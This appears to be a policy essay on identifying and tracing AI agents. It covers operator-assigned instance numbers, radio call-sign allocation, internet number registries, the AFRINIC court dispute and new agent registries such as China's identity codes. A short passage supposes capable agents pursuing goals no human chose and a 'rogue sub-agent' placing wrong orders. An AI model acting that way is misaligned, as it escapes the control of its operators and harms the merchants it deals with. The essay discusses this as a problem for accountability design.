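Under such a scheme, the Singapore company would receive one international identifier and add its own number for each instance, much as a firm with one telephone number assigns extensions. Two operators could both have an agent number 57 without confusion. McGuinness's draft similarly recommends identifiers that are web addresses under the attester's control. An international registry would then record operators, which are far fewer than instances and change more slowly.

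Flanagan is concerned that shared identifiers would let services connect a person's activities, such as managing a medical condition and looking for a new job. An operator could protect privacy by giving the same instance a different number at each service and keeping the list that links them.

*How to Count AIs* argues that naming the humans behind an agent, which it calls "thin" identity, is not enough. Capable agents may pursue goals that no human chose, and the law could deter them only by imposing consequences on the right group of agents with shared goals. Identifying that group requires "thick" identity, which does not follow the boundaries between models or instances. For example, seventeen copies with one goal might count as a single agent, and two copies with conflicting goals as two.

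The article proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. Any act that carries an A-corp's digital certificate would legally count as the company's own, so the company could not blame a rogue sub-agent, and a court would not have to count copies of an AI. The article predicts that A-corps would develop coherent goals over time because badly run ones would lose their money and computing power.

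Thick identity may become important for agents that work for long periods without supervision. But to get paid for the spare parts, the merchant needs a person or firm with money. An A-corp might not have enough, since the proposal favours limited liability for its owners. Countries would also have to create this kind of company in law, whereas they can already register ordinary ones.

A more practical problem with operator numbering is that the operator keeps the evidence. In the planner-agent case, the vendor cannot say which copy took the records, and an operator at fault has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. It could give all 200 copies the same number, or delete its list after a week. Common rules should therefore require operators to give a separate number to any copy they can stop separately, and to keep their lists and not reuse numbers for as long as someone could bring a claim.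 Someone who runs an agent under an invented name, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, could still stay outside the scheme, but a central register of instances would not prevent this either.

With those rules, having operators number their own instances seems better than registering every instance internationally. The merchant could find the company from its international identifier and use the instance number to tell it which instance to stop. Operators' identifiers would still have to be unique across borders, so countries would need a way to allocate them.

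## Sharing out identifiers among countries, as radio call signs do

Radio had a similar problem more than a century ago, because ships carried transmitters across borders. The solution was a treaty that gives each country blocks of call signs, which the country then assigns individually to the stations it licenses. Countries could share out identifiers for AI agents in the same way, but they would first have to agree on which country an agent belongs to.

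### How call signs got a nationality

Early wireless companies chose their own call letters, and nothing stopped two stations from choosing the same ones. In 1906, 27 countries signed a convention in Berlin. Its text, in the Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), required every station open to the public to have its own three-letter call. It also required an international bureau to list each station's call, name and nationality. A private company needed a licence from a ship's government to run a station on board.

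The convention obliged ship and coast stations to exchange messages whatever system each used. This was awkward for countries tied to one supplier. Italy signed on condition that it could wait to ratify until its contracts with Marconi's company ended, or until an earlier date if it could negotiate one.

Under the Berlin rules, the 17,576 possible three-letter call signs formed a single pool, so a call sign didn't show which country a station came from. The London convention of 1912 divided the pool among countries. Britain, for example, received all call signs starting with B, G or M, and the United States received those starting with N or W and some of those starting with K. The Washington conference of 1927 extended national prefixes to amateurs. Until then, a US amateur's call sign had started with a digit, and an amateur in another country could hold the same one.

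### The treaty today

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds its member states, which revise it every few years. Each country's administration, the government department or agency responsible for the ITU's treaties, carries out the rules.

Article 19 of the treaty, the ITU's *Identification of stations*, generally requires every transmission to be identifiable, by a signal or by other means, and bans false or misleading identification. Amateur, broadcasting and mobile stations, among others, should send an identification signal, which is often a call sign. Stations that send one must repeat it at least once an hour, or give it at the beginning and end of the transmission if hourly interruptions would be unreasonable. Some systems, such as radar, cannot always send an identification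 signal. But if a transmission without a signal could cause harmful interference abroad, the administration must make sure there is another way to identify it.

*Allocation of international series and assignment of call signs*, part of the ITU's article, uses "allocation" for giving a series of call signs to a country's administration and "assignment" for giving a station a call sign from that series. Administrations choose their own stations' call signs and notify the ITU of them, except those of amateur and experimental stations. The ITU's Secretary-General has to prevent duplicates and call signs that people might confuse with distress signals.

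Appendix 42 of the treaty lists each country's series. The ITU's *List of Ship Stations and Maritime Mobile Service Identity Assignments* (2024) also gives the three-digit codes that countries use for ships. These are the entries for the five countries in the spare parts case:

| Country | Role in the case | Call sign series | Ship codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Principal | PPA–PYZ, ZVA–ZZZ | 710 |
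| United States | Operator of the first agent | AAA–ALZ, KAA–KZZ, NAA–NZZ, WAA–WZZ | 338, 366–369 |
| Ireland | Servers | EIA–EJZ | 250 |
| Singapore | Operator of the sub-agent | 9VA–9VZ, S6A–S6Z | 563–566 |
| Japan | Merchant | JAA–JSZ, 7JA–7NZ, 8JA–8NZ | 431, 432 |

The first two characters of a call sign usually identify the country. For some series, including those starting with N or W, the first character is enough. A few pairs of countries share a two-character prefix, so a listener also needs the third character. For example, Eswatini has 3DA to 3DM, and Fiji has 3DN to 3DZ.

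### From W1AW to a licence holder

W1AW is the call sign of the American Radio Relay League, the US association of radio amateurs. The W shows that the station is American. The United States chooses the rest, and its Federal Communications Commission uses the digit 1 for New England. The letters AW distinguish the station from others that start with W1.

A listener in Japan who hears the call sign of the ARRL's headquarters station in Connecticut can find its first letter, W, in the ITU's table, which shows that it is a United States call sign. The listener can then identify the station by looking up the full call sign in the FCC's public licence database. The ITU couldn't identify the station because administrations don't notify it of amateur call signs. If the FCC kept its records private, the listener would know only which administration to ask.

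Anyone can transmit the call sign W1AW, so amateur radio operators have had to add a credential. The ARRL's *Logbook of the World*, a service for confirming radio contacts, issues certificates to people who show that they hold a call sign. For a US call sign such as N7NG, it asks for no documents and instead sends a postcard. This check is cheap and works because the FCC already has the holder's postal address.

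### A ship's nine digits

Many ships also have a maritime mobile service identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number that their radios can send automatically. In the MMSI 563123456, for example, the first three digits are the maritime identification digits (MID), and 563 belongs to Singapore. The other six digits distinguish the ship, so each MID allows one million numbers. Singapore has four MIDs and therefore four million numbers.

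Anyone can look up the number in the ITU's free online database, which lists details such as the ship's name, call sign, registration number and tonnage. Only administrations can change the entries, and the ITU takes no responsibility for their accuracy. An entry can also name an "accounting authority", which handles billing between the ship and the companies that carry its messages. An administration registers each accounting authority and should review its finances periodically. The Japanese merchant might find a similar intermediary more useful than the Brazilian firm's name, since the merchant mainly wants to be paid.

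The country code is not fully reliable. According to the ITU's *Identities in the maritime mobile service*, it shows the responsible administration only "in principle". Some codes stand for a territory, such as 303 for Alaska, and others for no country.

The ITU's *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026) covers the exceptions, such as a ship's lifeboat. The lifeboat gets its own number, made up of 98, the MID and four more digits, and the administration registers it with a link to the parent ship. This resembles a sub-agent whose record names its parent, but the sub-agent in the merchant's case, unlike a lifeboat, belongs to another company in another country.

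Devices that signal a person overboard don't have a country code. Their numbers start with 972, followed by two digits for the manufacturer and a four-digit sequence number that restarts after 9999. Three extra characters are meant to make the full identity unique. For one class of autonomous radio devices, the ITU accepts duplicates. Maritime identifiers therefore omit nationality, and sometimes aren't unique, for small, mass-produced devices, which agent instances resemble more than they resemble ships.

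### When a country needs more numbers

A country can request another MID once it has used more than 80% of its existing one and expects to reach 90%. It must have notified the ITU of all its earlier assignments, and it should try to reuse the numbers of ships that have left its register. A country can't claim more MIDs than its number of notified ship stations divided by 1,000, plus one, so a country with 2,500 ships could have three.

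This cap makes more sense in light of an older version of the rules, which measured use by the numbers ending in three zeros. Each MID has a million numbers, but only 1,000 of them end that way. Panama has 12 MIDs, enough for 12 million ships.

Call signs are less scarce. By the ITU's count, a two-character prefix ending in a letter allows 222,084 ship call signs. The ITU can allocate new series if the existing ones run out, and its Secretary-General can change allocations provisionally between conferences. The allocation table also has room for new countries, such as South Sudan, which has Z8A to Z8Z.

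Agent instances would use up such numbers much faster, which is another reason to give the international numbers to operators. Large countries have millions of companies, so even operator numbers would need more than six digits.

### What could carry over to agents

Allocating identifiers first to countries and then within them should work well for agents. A merchant's software would need only a short table of country prefixes to find the right national registry. Countries that disagree about what an operator must disclose could still avoid issuing the same identifier twice. Each country could also divide its own share, just as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Call signs* sets aside some US blocks for the Army and others for the Air Force.

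Another advantage is that no international body would need to keep a list of everyone who runs an agent. Such a list would attract thieves and be hard to keep up to date. However, tracing an agent would depend on the quality of one country's records and that country's willingness to share them.

A merchant could see from a visible prefix which state to approach, without every service learning the operator's name. This would give operators some privacy, but it would also let services easily refuse every agent from a particular country. A Japanese merchant that had lost money to one Singaporean operator might block all the others, including honest ones. Services should not treat the prefix as a measure of trustworthiness, because it only shows which state keeps the operator's record.

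Article 19's rule on relays may be its most useful for delegation chains. When several stations relay traffic in a common circuit, each must, as far as practicable, transmit its own identification or that of all the stations involved. Under a similar rule, the Singapore company's agent would give the merchant the identifiers of both its own operator and the US company.

The duty to identify is harder to apply to AI agents, because for radio it is tied to a licence. A government can make identification a condition of a station's licence and revoke the licence if the station doesn't comply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Call Signs and Other Forms of Identifying Radio Transmissions* requires US stations to identify their transmissions, partly so that the government can enforce radio treaties. But in most countries, people can run an agent without anyone's permission. To impose the duty on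 agents, a government would need a new law, or services would have to refuse agents without identifiers.

Most radio transmitters today, including phones, don't use call signs either. For automated mobile systems, the ITU accepts identification through a registration database, as long as the system can link the calling number to a particular user. It lists the purposes of identification as billing, answering distress calls and avoiding interference. Phones are probably a better model for agents than ships, because a phone company serves many customers and keeps the records that connect each one to a number. The Singapore and US companies are in a similar position.

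### Built, hosted and used in different countries

Before a country can issue an identifier to an agent, someone has to decide that the country is responsible for that agent. Radio uses a simple test based on territory. For a station on land, this is the territory where the station is located. For a mobile station, it is the territory of the administration responsible for it, so a Singaporean ship keeps its Singaporean number in Tokyo Bay.

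The location test would make the US company's agent Irish, because it runs on servers in Ireland. This has some appeal, since Ireland could order the data centre to switch the agent off. But the company could move the agent to another country within minutes, or split one task among data centres in several countries. The agent would then need a new nationality, or more than one, although nothing that mattered to the merchant had changed.

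Brazil has a claim because the principal is there and would owe the money. But if the principal's country determined the prefix, one agent serving customers in thirty countries would need thirty prefixes. The country where a developer built the agent is not much better as a basis for the prefix. In this case the developer and the operator are the same US company, but a developer that publishes its software may not know who runs it.

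Japan could also require a licence for any agent that deals with Japanese merchants. The ITU's rules for amateur radio are somewhat similar, in that each country decides whether a visitor with a foreign licence may transmit there. But a visiting amateur may need permission in only one or two countries a year. An agent comparing prices might contact services in twenty countries in a minute, and few small firms could manage that many licences.

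### What would an inspector inspect?

Under the Berlin rules, a ship's station had to use a tuned system, handle at least twelve words a minute and normally stay within one kilowatt. An inspector could check these on board and expect them to be much the same the next day. An inspector today could also test how an AI agent behaves with a particular model, prompt and set of tools, but the operator could change any of them the same day.

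The rules for people are equally hard to apply to AI agents. The Department of the Navy's text required a ship's telegraph operator to hold a government certificate. The certificate stated that the operator could adjust the apparatus, could send and receive twenty words a minute, and knew the regulations. It also stated that the government had bound the operator to secrecy. US law, as reproduced in DINF's *Transmitting apparatus; operator's license*, similarly let only licensed people operate licensed stations, although the FCC could waive this requirement in many cases.

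A company that runs thousands of agent instances has no equivalent of the telegraph operator. A government could examine the agents instead, perhaps by having them make trial purchases and checking whether they stay within a budget. This would catch some bad products, but an agent that does well in a trial may still behave badly when faced with a different prompt or a dishonest supplier.

It would be more useful to examine whether the company could work out which instance had sent a given request, stop that instance and say which customer it was working for. An inspector could place a test order through the company's agent, complain about it at three in the morning and time the response. The result would still be useful after a change of model, because it would depend mainly on the company's records and staff. It would not show that the agent was safe, just as a radio certificate did not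 show that its holder would send only honest messages.

### Using the operator's country

These problems become much smaller if the prefix belongs to the operator instead of the agent. A company has a place of registration, which doesn't change when it moves its software to another server. The country where it is registered already keeps a record of it and has some power over it. This is close to how ship registration works, and it fits a scheme in which operators number their own instances.

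Suppose the 400 orders carried the invented identifier SG-4821-0057. SG would stand for Singapore, 4821 for the company and 0057 for the instance. The merchant could ask Singapore's registry who held 4821, then tell the company to stop instance 0057. If the relay rule applied, the orders would also carry an identifier starting with US for the company that had delegated the purchase. The servers' location in Ireland would not matter.

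I would expect this to be the best way of assigning a nationality, but it leaves several gaps.

The first concerns companies. The US company could run its agent through an Irish subsidiary, which would change the prefix without changing who controlled the agent. Corporate groups could pick a lenient country, as shipowners do with open registers. The United States would also have to organise its share, because states register companies there. It could give each state a block, as it has done with call signs for the Army and the Air Force.

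People who run agents without a company, as MJ Rathbun's operator appears to have done, are harder to cover. A country could register them, as it licenses radio amateurs, but those who want to stay hidden would not apply.

Companies also move, merge and close. When a ship changes its flag, its old and new administrations are supposed to replace its MMSI. The old number can become available again after two years or two editions of the ship list, whichever is longer. That would be too soon to reuse an agent's identifier if the merchant could still bring a claim. A registry for operators should also record which new identifier replaced each old one.

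The largest gap in the merchant's case is the Brazilian firm. It doesn't run an agent, so it would have no operator identifier, and no prefix on the order would point to Brazil. The merchant would still need a way to get the firm's name from the US company's customer records. The merchant also couldn't be sure that SG-4821-0057 was genuine.

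## Running a common registry, as internet numbering does

A merchant with an order marked SG-4821-0057 needs a record of who holds 4821 and assurance that nobody else has the same number. Internet registries have kept such a record for the internet's own numbers for decades. No treaty obliges networks to use it, but almost all do.

### How a number reaches a network

Internet numbering covers IP addresses and autonomous system (AS) numbers. An AS number identifies a network that sets its own routing policy, such as a telephone company's. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) describes the hierarchy that allocates both. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is at the top. IANA is a role rather than an organisation, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, performs it.

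IANA allocates IP addresses to five regional internet registries: AFRINIC (Africa), APNIC (parts of Asia and the Pacific), ARIN (North America and parts of the Caribbean), LACNIC (Latin America and parts of the Caribbean) and RIPE NCC (Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia). These allocate addresses to local registries, typically internet providers, which assign them to their customers.

The table follows one address block and one AS number down the chain.

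| Level | Address block 154.80.0.0/12 | AS number 6762 |
|---|---|---|
| IANA | Lists AFRINIC as administrator of all addresses starting with 154 | Gave RIPE NCC a range that includes 6762 |
| Regional registry | AFRINIC allocated the block to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company, in July 2013 | RIPE NCC assigned the number to Sparkle, an Italian carrier |
| Local registry | Cloud Innovation can pass smaller blocks to customers | No further step |
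| Network | A customer's network announces its block to other networks | Sparkle puts 6762 in its own announcements |

The "/12" fixes the first 12 of an address's 32 bits, which leaves 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 addresses. Cloud Innovation received three more blocks over the next three years, bringing its total to 6,291,456 addresses, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. IANA doesn't need to know about the company or its customers, because each level records only what it has handed to the next.

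Domain names work differently, because companies sell them. ICANN signs a contract with one registry for each general ending. Verisign, for example, runs .com and .net. Registrars, which ICANN accredits, then sell names to the public for a yearly fee. A buyer doesn't have to show a need for a name, whereas a network asking for addresses has usually had to explain what it will do with them. The contracts also give ICANN a hold over the sellers, since a registrar without accreditation can't sell .com names. (Country endings such as .jp mostly follow national rules.)

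### Why networks comply

Networks find routes by announcing to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. If two networks announce the same addresses, some routers send traffic to one and some to the other, so each loses part of its traffic. If a network makes up its own addresses, replies may never reach it, because many large carriers check registry records before they accept a customer's announcements.

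Network operators, rather than the registries, enforce this on one another, mainly to keep their own customers connected. Housley and colleagues place the announcement of addresses outside the registry system. Enforcement is patchy, and networks sometimes announce addresses that belong to others, by mistake or to steal traffic. But a network that wants reliable service has a strong reason to hold a number that everyone else recognises as its own.

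### The end of US stewardship

Until 2016 the US government had a formal hold on the system, because ICANN performed the IANA role under a contract with the Department of Commerce. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this stewardship, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. For numbers, the regional registries replaced it with their own contract, under which ICANN supplies the service and the registries can move it to another provider.

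Most networks would have noticed no change, because the department had not been choosing who received addresses. The registries also had long experience by then. RIPE NCC dates from 1992, APNIC from 1993 and ARIN from 1997, all before ICANN in 1998, according to a timeline from ICANN's council on number policy (ASO AC, 2026). A new registry for agents would lack that experience and might need government backing for longer.

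### Finding the name behind a number

A registry can keep numbers unique without knowing much about who holds them. The internet's registries also collected names and contact details, partly so that operators could reach each other when something broke. They published these details through a lookup service called WHOIS. A domain's WHOIS record used to list the holder's name, postal address, email address and telephone number, the registrar, and the dates of registration and expiry. The record for an address block lists the organisation and a contact for faults or abuse.

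NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, examined about 1,400 domain records for ICANN and reported in 2010 that only 23% were fully accurate. To count as fully accurate, a record needed a deliverable address linked to the named holder, who also had to confirm the registration. About twice as many records passed a looser test. ICANN has since required registrars to verify an email address or telephone number, which confirms that someone responds there but doesn't establish that person's identity.

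Most domain holders' names disappeared from public records after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and ICANN allowed registrars to hide personal data. Many registrars hid nearly everything, because separating Europeans from everyone else, or people from companies, takes work. Interisle, a consultancy, estimated in 2021 that 86.5% of domain holders could not be identified through public lookups, up from 24% before the change. These figures include holders who use a proxy service to keep their names out of the record. Interisle also thought that registrars were hiding perhaps five times as much as the law required.

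The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) is replacing WHOIS, which ICANN stopped requiring for most general domain endings in January 2025. WHOIS returns text in whatever layout the server uses, while RDAP returns labelled fields that software can read. RDAP can also show a logged-in police officer more data than the public sees, but it doesn't determine who should get that extra data. ARIN also wants to move its number records fully to RDAP, according to a headline in Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*.

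Anyone who wants a hidden name has to request it. In November 2023 ICANN opened a pilot service that forwards these requests to registrars that choose to take part. By ICANN's figures, registrars approved between a fifth and a quarter of the requests. This rate probably understates the chances of a well-founded request, since some requests were incomplete or gave no good reason. But it leaves out registrars that never joined, and an approved request may reveal only a proxy service or a false name. CircleID's *From Policy to Practice* describes Project Jake, an open-source framework for testing how requesters could prove who they are and how registrars could handle standard requests.

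A registry for agent operators could avoid some of this by separating companies from individuals at the start. A company's name is rarely private, so the registry could publish it and withhold only the details of people. It should also check the name against a company register before issuing the identifier, so that a false name is caught before an agent places 400 wrong orders.

### Certificates for addresses

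A WHOIS record can help a person judge whether a network should be using an address, but routers need something they can check automatically. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides signed records for this. Suppose a provider with AS number 64500 holds the block 203.0.113.0/24. (Both numbers are reserved for examples.)

1. **Certificate.** The regional registry signs a certificate that lists the provider's addresses.
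2. **Authorisation.** The provider signs a route origin authorisation (ROA), a statement that AS 64500 may announce 203.0.113.0/24.
3. **Publication.** The provider, or the registry on its behalf, places the ROA in a public repository.
4. **Checking.** Other networks download it and follow the signatures back to the regional registry's key.
5. **Routing.** Their routers compare announcements with the checked ROAs. An announcement of the block from AS 64500 is valid, and one from AS 64501 is invalid. If no ROA covers a block, the result is "not found".

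As *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains, each network then makes its own routing decision. Networks usually reject invalid routes and accept those without a record. Sparkle (AS 6762) began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of routes worldwide were valid in March, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid. In a separate count, Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) found that route origin authorizations (ROAs) covered 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 announced blocks, or 67.4%, on 29 June. Engineers published the basic design in 2012, but ROAs did not cover a majority of IPv4 routes until 1 May 2024, according to Madory and Snijders's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024).

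A national registry can greatly speed up the adoption of ROAs. Kentik, a company that monitors networks, reported that coverage in China rose from 4% to 81% after the national registry began publishing ROAs for the main internet providers. Kentik also reported that a mistake during North Korea's rollout of a ROA for its four blocks of 256 addresses took the whole country offline. Networks that check these records were already rejecting routes that failed the check, so no foreign authority had to order anyone to cut North Korea off.

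RPKI has two limits that matter for agents. The first, a technical one, is that a ROA covers only the network where a route starts, so an attacker can put the right AS number at the end of a false path. A newer kind of record lists each network's upstream providers, which helps others spot impossible paths, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for only about 0.5% of networks.

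The second limit is the system's purpose. A certificate shows that somebody holds certain addresses, though it need not carry the holder's real name, and a ROA shows which network may announce them. If the 400 orders came from a properly certified address in Singapore, the merchant would know that they had probably come through the right network, but not which of the network's customers had sent them, let alone which agent.

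### A registry in one country's courts

AFRINIC is a company in Mauritius, so Mauritian courts can freeze its accounts, put someone else in charge or dissolve it. In 2021, AFRINIC tried to take back Cloud Innovation's addresses. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces the conflict to a policy dispute over using addresses outside their region. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* reports measurements linking 81% of those addresses to Cloud Innovation, though an address's location alone does not prove a breach of contract.

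Lu Heng, who controls the company, rejects the premise and argues in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* that regional registries should protect the records without controlling who owns addresses or where they go. ICANN, by contrast, describes addresses as public resources that AFRINIC manages but does not own, according to CircleID's *ICANN warns of governance crisis at AFRINIC amid allegations and legal challenges*.

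Cloud Innovation took AFRINIC to court, and Techweez's *Afrinet internet registry placed under receivership* (2023) describes an order that froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's accounts. By the dates in AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, the order lasted twelve weeks before a judge declared it void. Cloud Innovation also applied to seize all 6.9 million of AFRINIC's unused addresses, but the court set the application aside within four days. AFRINIC now lists 95 numbered matters, some brought by other companies. It won many of them, but even a case it wins can take months and run up legal fees.

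In September 2023 the Supreme Court appointed a receiver to preserve the registry and organise the election of a board. According to ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025), written for South Africa's internet providers, the receiver annulled the first election, in June 2025, after several parties complained to the police of voting fraud. The following month Cloud Innovation petitioned to wind AFRINIC up. The government of Mauritius then made AFRINIC a "declared company", in a notice reproduced in *AfriNIC news*. In August Cloud Innovation obtained an interim order against an inspection.

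AFRINIC is partly working again. Its members elected a board in September 2025, according to a letter to the Mauritian prime minister from the regional registries' joint organisation (NRO, 2025). *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports that members discussed address management and renewing community leadership at AFRINIC's 38th public policy meeting. But the winding-up case is still open. The court let ICANN join it in May, according to AFRINIC (2026), and CircleID's article on the case cites an unnamed judge who expects it back in court in February 2027.

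Who belongs to AFRINIC depends on another register, kept by the Mauritian government's Registrar of Companies. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil* (2025) reports that the Registrar gave Cloud Innovation a status that in effect let it take part in governing AFRINIC. The Supreme Court called the registration erroneous. Williams (2026), in *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*, reports that the company now relies on a new extract from October 2026 and disputes the receiver's request to remove it.

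Throughout, networks in Africa could keep using their existing addresses, because routers work even when the registry in Mauritius has no functioning board. The disruption affected networks that needed new addresses or a decision from the registry. A registry for agents would be less robust, because its records would change every time an operator moved, merged or closed, and a merchant looking up SG-4821 would need the current record.

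An agent registry would at least face fewer disputes over supply. IPv4 addresses are scarce and companies pay for them, whereas a scheme with long identifiers would never run out. Lawsuits would more likely be about the registry refusing or cancelling an identifier, especially if an operator could not do business without one.

### Rules for replacing a registry

ICANN adopted the policy for recognising regional registries in 2001. It contains ten criteria for admitting a registry but no procedure for removing one, as Domain Brief points out. Its proposed replacement is the ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*. Under version 3.4, the council's final draft:

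- Each registry faces an audit at least every five years, and members or other registries can request a narrower review in between.
- No person or group of affiliated companies may have effective control of a registry.
- A registry must regularly share enough records and systems for an emergency operator to take over its services.
- ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries can appoint an emergency operator for up to 90 days, and can renew the arrangement.
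- ICANN can remove a registry only with the support of two-thirds of the others, and only after giving it a reasonable chance to fix its failings.

With five registries, two-thirds of the other four means three. ICANN therefore cannot remove a registry alone, but two reluctant registries could keep a failing one in place.

The emergency operator would probably have helped AFRINIC's members most. They could have received new addresses while the lawsuits continued, though the other registries would have had to renew the arrangement many times. The draft requires a failing registry to cooperate in the handover, but a receiver or liquidator answers to a judge, who could forbid that cooperation. Since each registry must have its headquarters in its own region, a replacement for AFRINIC would also be subject to some country's courts. This could also help members, because the draft requires registries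 to give them access to a fair way of enforcing their rights, and a registry beyond the reach of any court might not do that.

The rules are not yet in force. The ASO AC gave its draft to the NRO's executive council in July 2026, according to APNIC's *ASO AC delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026), and published it on 1 September. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* leaves any further consultation to the executive council. NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline* scheduled adoption for the fourth quarter of 2026, by a procedure that the executive council and ICANN still had to determine.

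An agent registry should have such rules before it opens, along with up-to-date copies of its records in more than one country. If Singapore's registry stopped working, the merchant could at least find out from another registry who had held 4821 on the day of the orders.

### An agent can do without a number

The comparison with internet numbering is weakest on compliance. A network without a recognised number has trouble exchanging traffic, but an agent without an agent number can still fill in an order form, because its operator's internet provider has already supplied the address it needs. If two operators used the same agent number, their agents would keep working, and the duplicate would cause problems only for someone trying to trace an order.

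An IP address can't serve as the agent's number either, because it only shows where to send data, and agents share addresses and change them. Addresses can also be leased, so a lookup for one in the block at 154.80.0.0 may lead to a company in Seychelles even if the network leasing it is on another continent.

Merchants would not solve this by copying the routers' policy, which would mean refusing agents with false identifiers but accepting those with none. The policy protects routing because the ROA belongs to the address, so someone who hijacks a signed block can't remove the owner's ROA and have the route treated as "not found". But an operator that expected trouble could leave out its agent's identifier, and the agent would be treated like any other unidentified visitor.

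So agents without identifiers would have to be at a disadvantage. One way to do this is for services that many agents depend on to require an identifier. Card networks could ask for one before processing an agent's payment, and cloud companies before hosting an agent. Firms that filter traffic for many websites could slow down unidentified agents. A few such companies could change operators' behaviour quickly, much as large carriers did by rejecting invalid routes. They would also gain considerable power over who may run an agent, and an individual developer with no company registration could be shut out. Discovery services, including those based on domain names, could offer a milder incentive by listing only agents with a registered operator.

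A merchant could also act alone. The Japanese merchant might ship parts on credit only when its software had checked an identifier on the order, and ask everyone else to pay in advance. It would not need to work out which buyers were agents, because the same terms would apply to any unidentified buyer. An operator that wanted to stay anonymous could still order 400 wrong parts, but it would have to pay for them first. The merchant would benefit immediately, even if no other merchant did the same. Honest operators would have a reason to register, since their customers would get better terms.

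## Building registries and discovery for AI agents

To ship on credit only to identified buyers, the Japanese merchant must look up the identifier on each order, so it needs to know which registry to search. Governments, companies and open-source projects set up several kinds of registry in 2025 and 2026, and an agent listed in one may not appear in any other.

### China's identity codes

China has gone a long way towards an official scheme. In May 2026 it published GB/Z 185-2026, seven documents that define its Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May. The other parts cover the overall architecture, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. The "Z" means that the documents are guidance, which companies don't have to follow, at least for now.

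According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), an agent first has to pass a registration provider's checks. The provider then opens an account for the agent, allocates a code and issues credentials. The scheme also allows a registration to be suspended and later reactivated or revoked.

Two agents have to authenticate each other before they interact. This would help the merchant, which gets no card from its caller under A2A.

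### Reading a code

*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a draft posted with the IETF, lists what an "Agent Identity Code" may contain. The Chinese standard is a separate document and may arrange its codes differently, but the two designs are similar. Both divide the system into five domains, four of which have the same names.

| Part of the code | What the merchant could learn from it |
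|---|---|
| Registration centre | Which registry to ask |
| Agent provider | Which company supplied the agent |
| Serial number of the agent | Which of that company's agents it was |
| Serial number of the instance | Which running copy it was |
| Check code | Whether somebody has mistyped the code |

The draft's code includes a product number and a check code, which the invented identifier SG-4821-0057 lacks. The merchant would first ask the registration centre who held the provider number. The answer should be the Singapore company, since the draft expects providers to run their own agents in most cases. The company could then use the two serial numbers to find the copy that placed the orders.

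A check code is one or two characters calculated from the rest of the code, like the last digit of a credit card number. It catches most typing errors but not forgeries, because a forger can do the same calculation. The *ACPs SDK* on PyPI, a public software kit for the related protocols, includes functions for checking a full code's format and splitting it into its parts. A merchant's software could do both automatically, and would contact the registry only to look up the name the numbers stand for.

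The ministry says there will be one code for each agent, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an agent. Every part of the code is optional in the draft, so a provider could leave out the instance number and give every copy the same code.

The draft's list also has no country field. This hardly matters within China, but if Singapore or Brazil adopted the same codes, someone would have to ensure that no two countries' registration centres used the same number.

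### Two thousand codes

Registration providers issued the first codes at a ceremony in Beijing in July 2026. CCTV News's *Issuing ID Cards to "AI"!* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000, for agents in important industries. This is enough to test the registration process, but not the scheme at scale. If the firm in McGuinness's example gave every sub-agent a code, it would need 2,000 in less than half a day.

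Trials had begun in December 2025, when 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, became the first pilot users of the protocols, according to Ma Aiping's *Eight National Standards on Agent Interconnection Officially Released*. (The official lists have seven standards, not eight.) SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the Standardization Administration of China plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilots have tested it. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code. A foreign firm whose agent buys from Chinese merchants would then want to know whether that counts as operating in China.

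China is also promoting the series abroad. CCTV News reports that an English translation is public and that Russian and Arabic versions will follow. China will also work with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to spread the series, according to CCTV. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to propose its agent protocols to international bodies, including the ITU, which runs the call sign system.

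Singapore belongs to ASEAN, so the company in the spare parts case could one day have a code in the Chinese format. The merchant would still need access to the registry that issued the code, because two countries can use the same format and keep separate records, as they do with passports.

### Seven other ways to list an agent

Outside China, most designs began in 2025 and came from companies or open-source projects:

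- **MCP Registry** is a public list of MCP servers. It therefore covers tools rather than agents.
- **Published A2A cards** need no registry, because each operator puts its card on its own website.
- **AGNTCY**, a Linux Foundation project that Cisco helped start, spreads its directory over many computers, or nodes.
- **NANDA**, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps a small index that points to fuller records elsewhere.
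- **Microsoft Entra Agent ID** extends the directory in which a company manages its employees' accounts to the company's agents.
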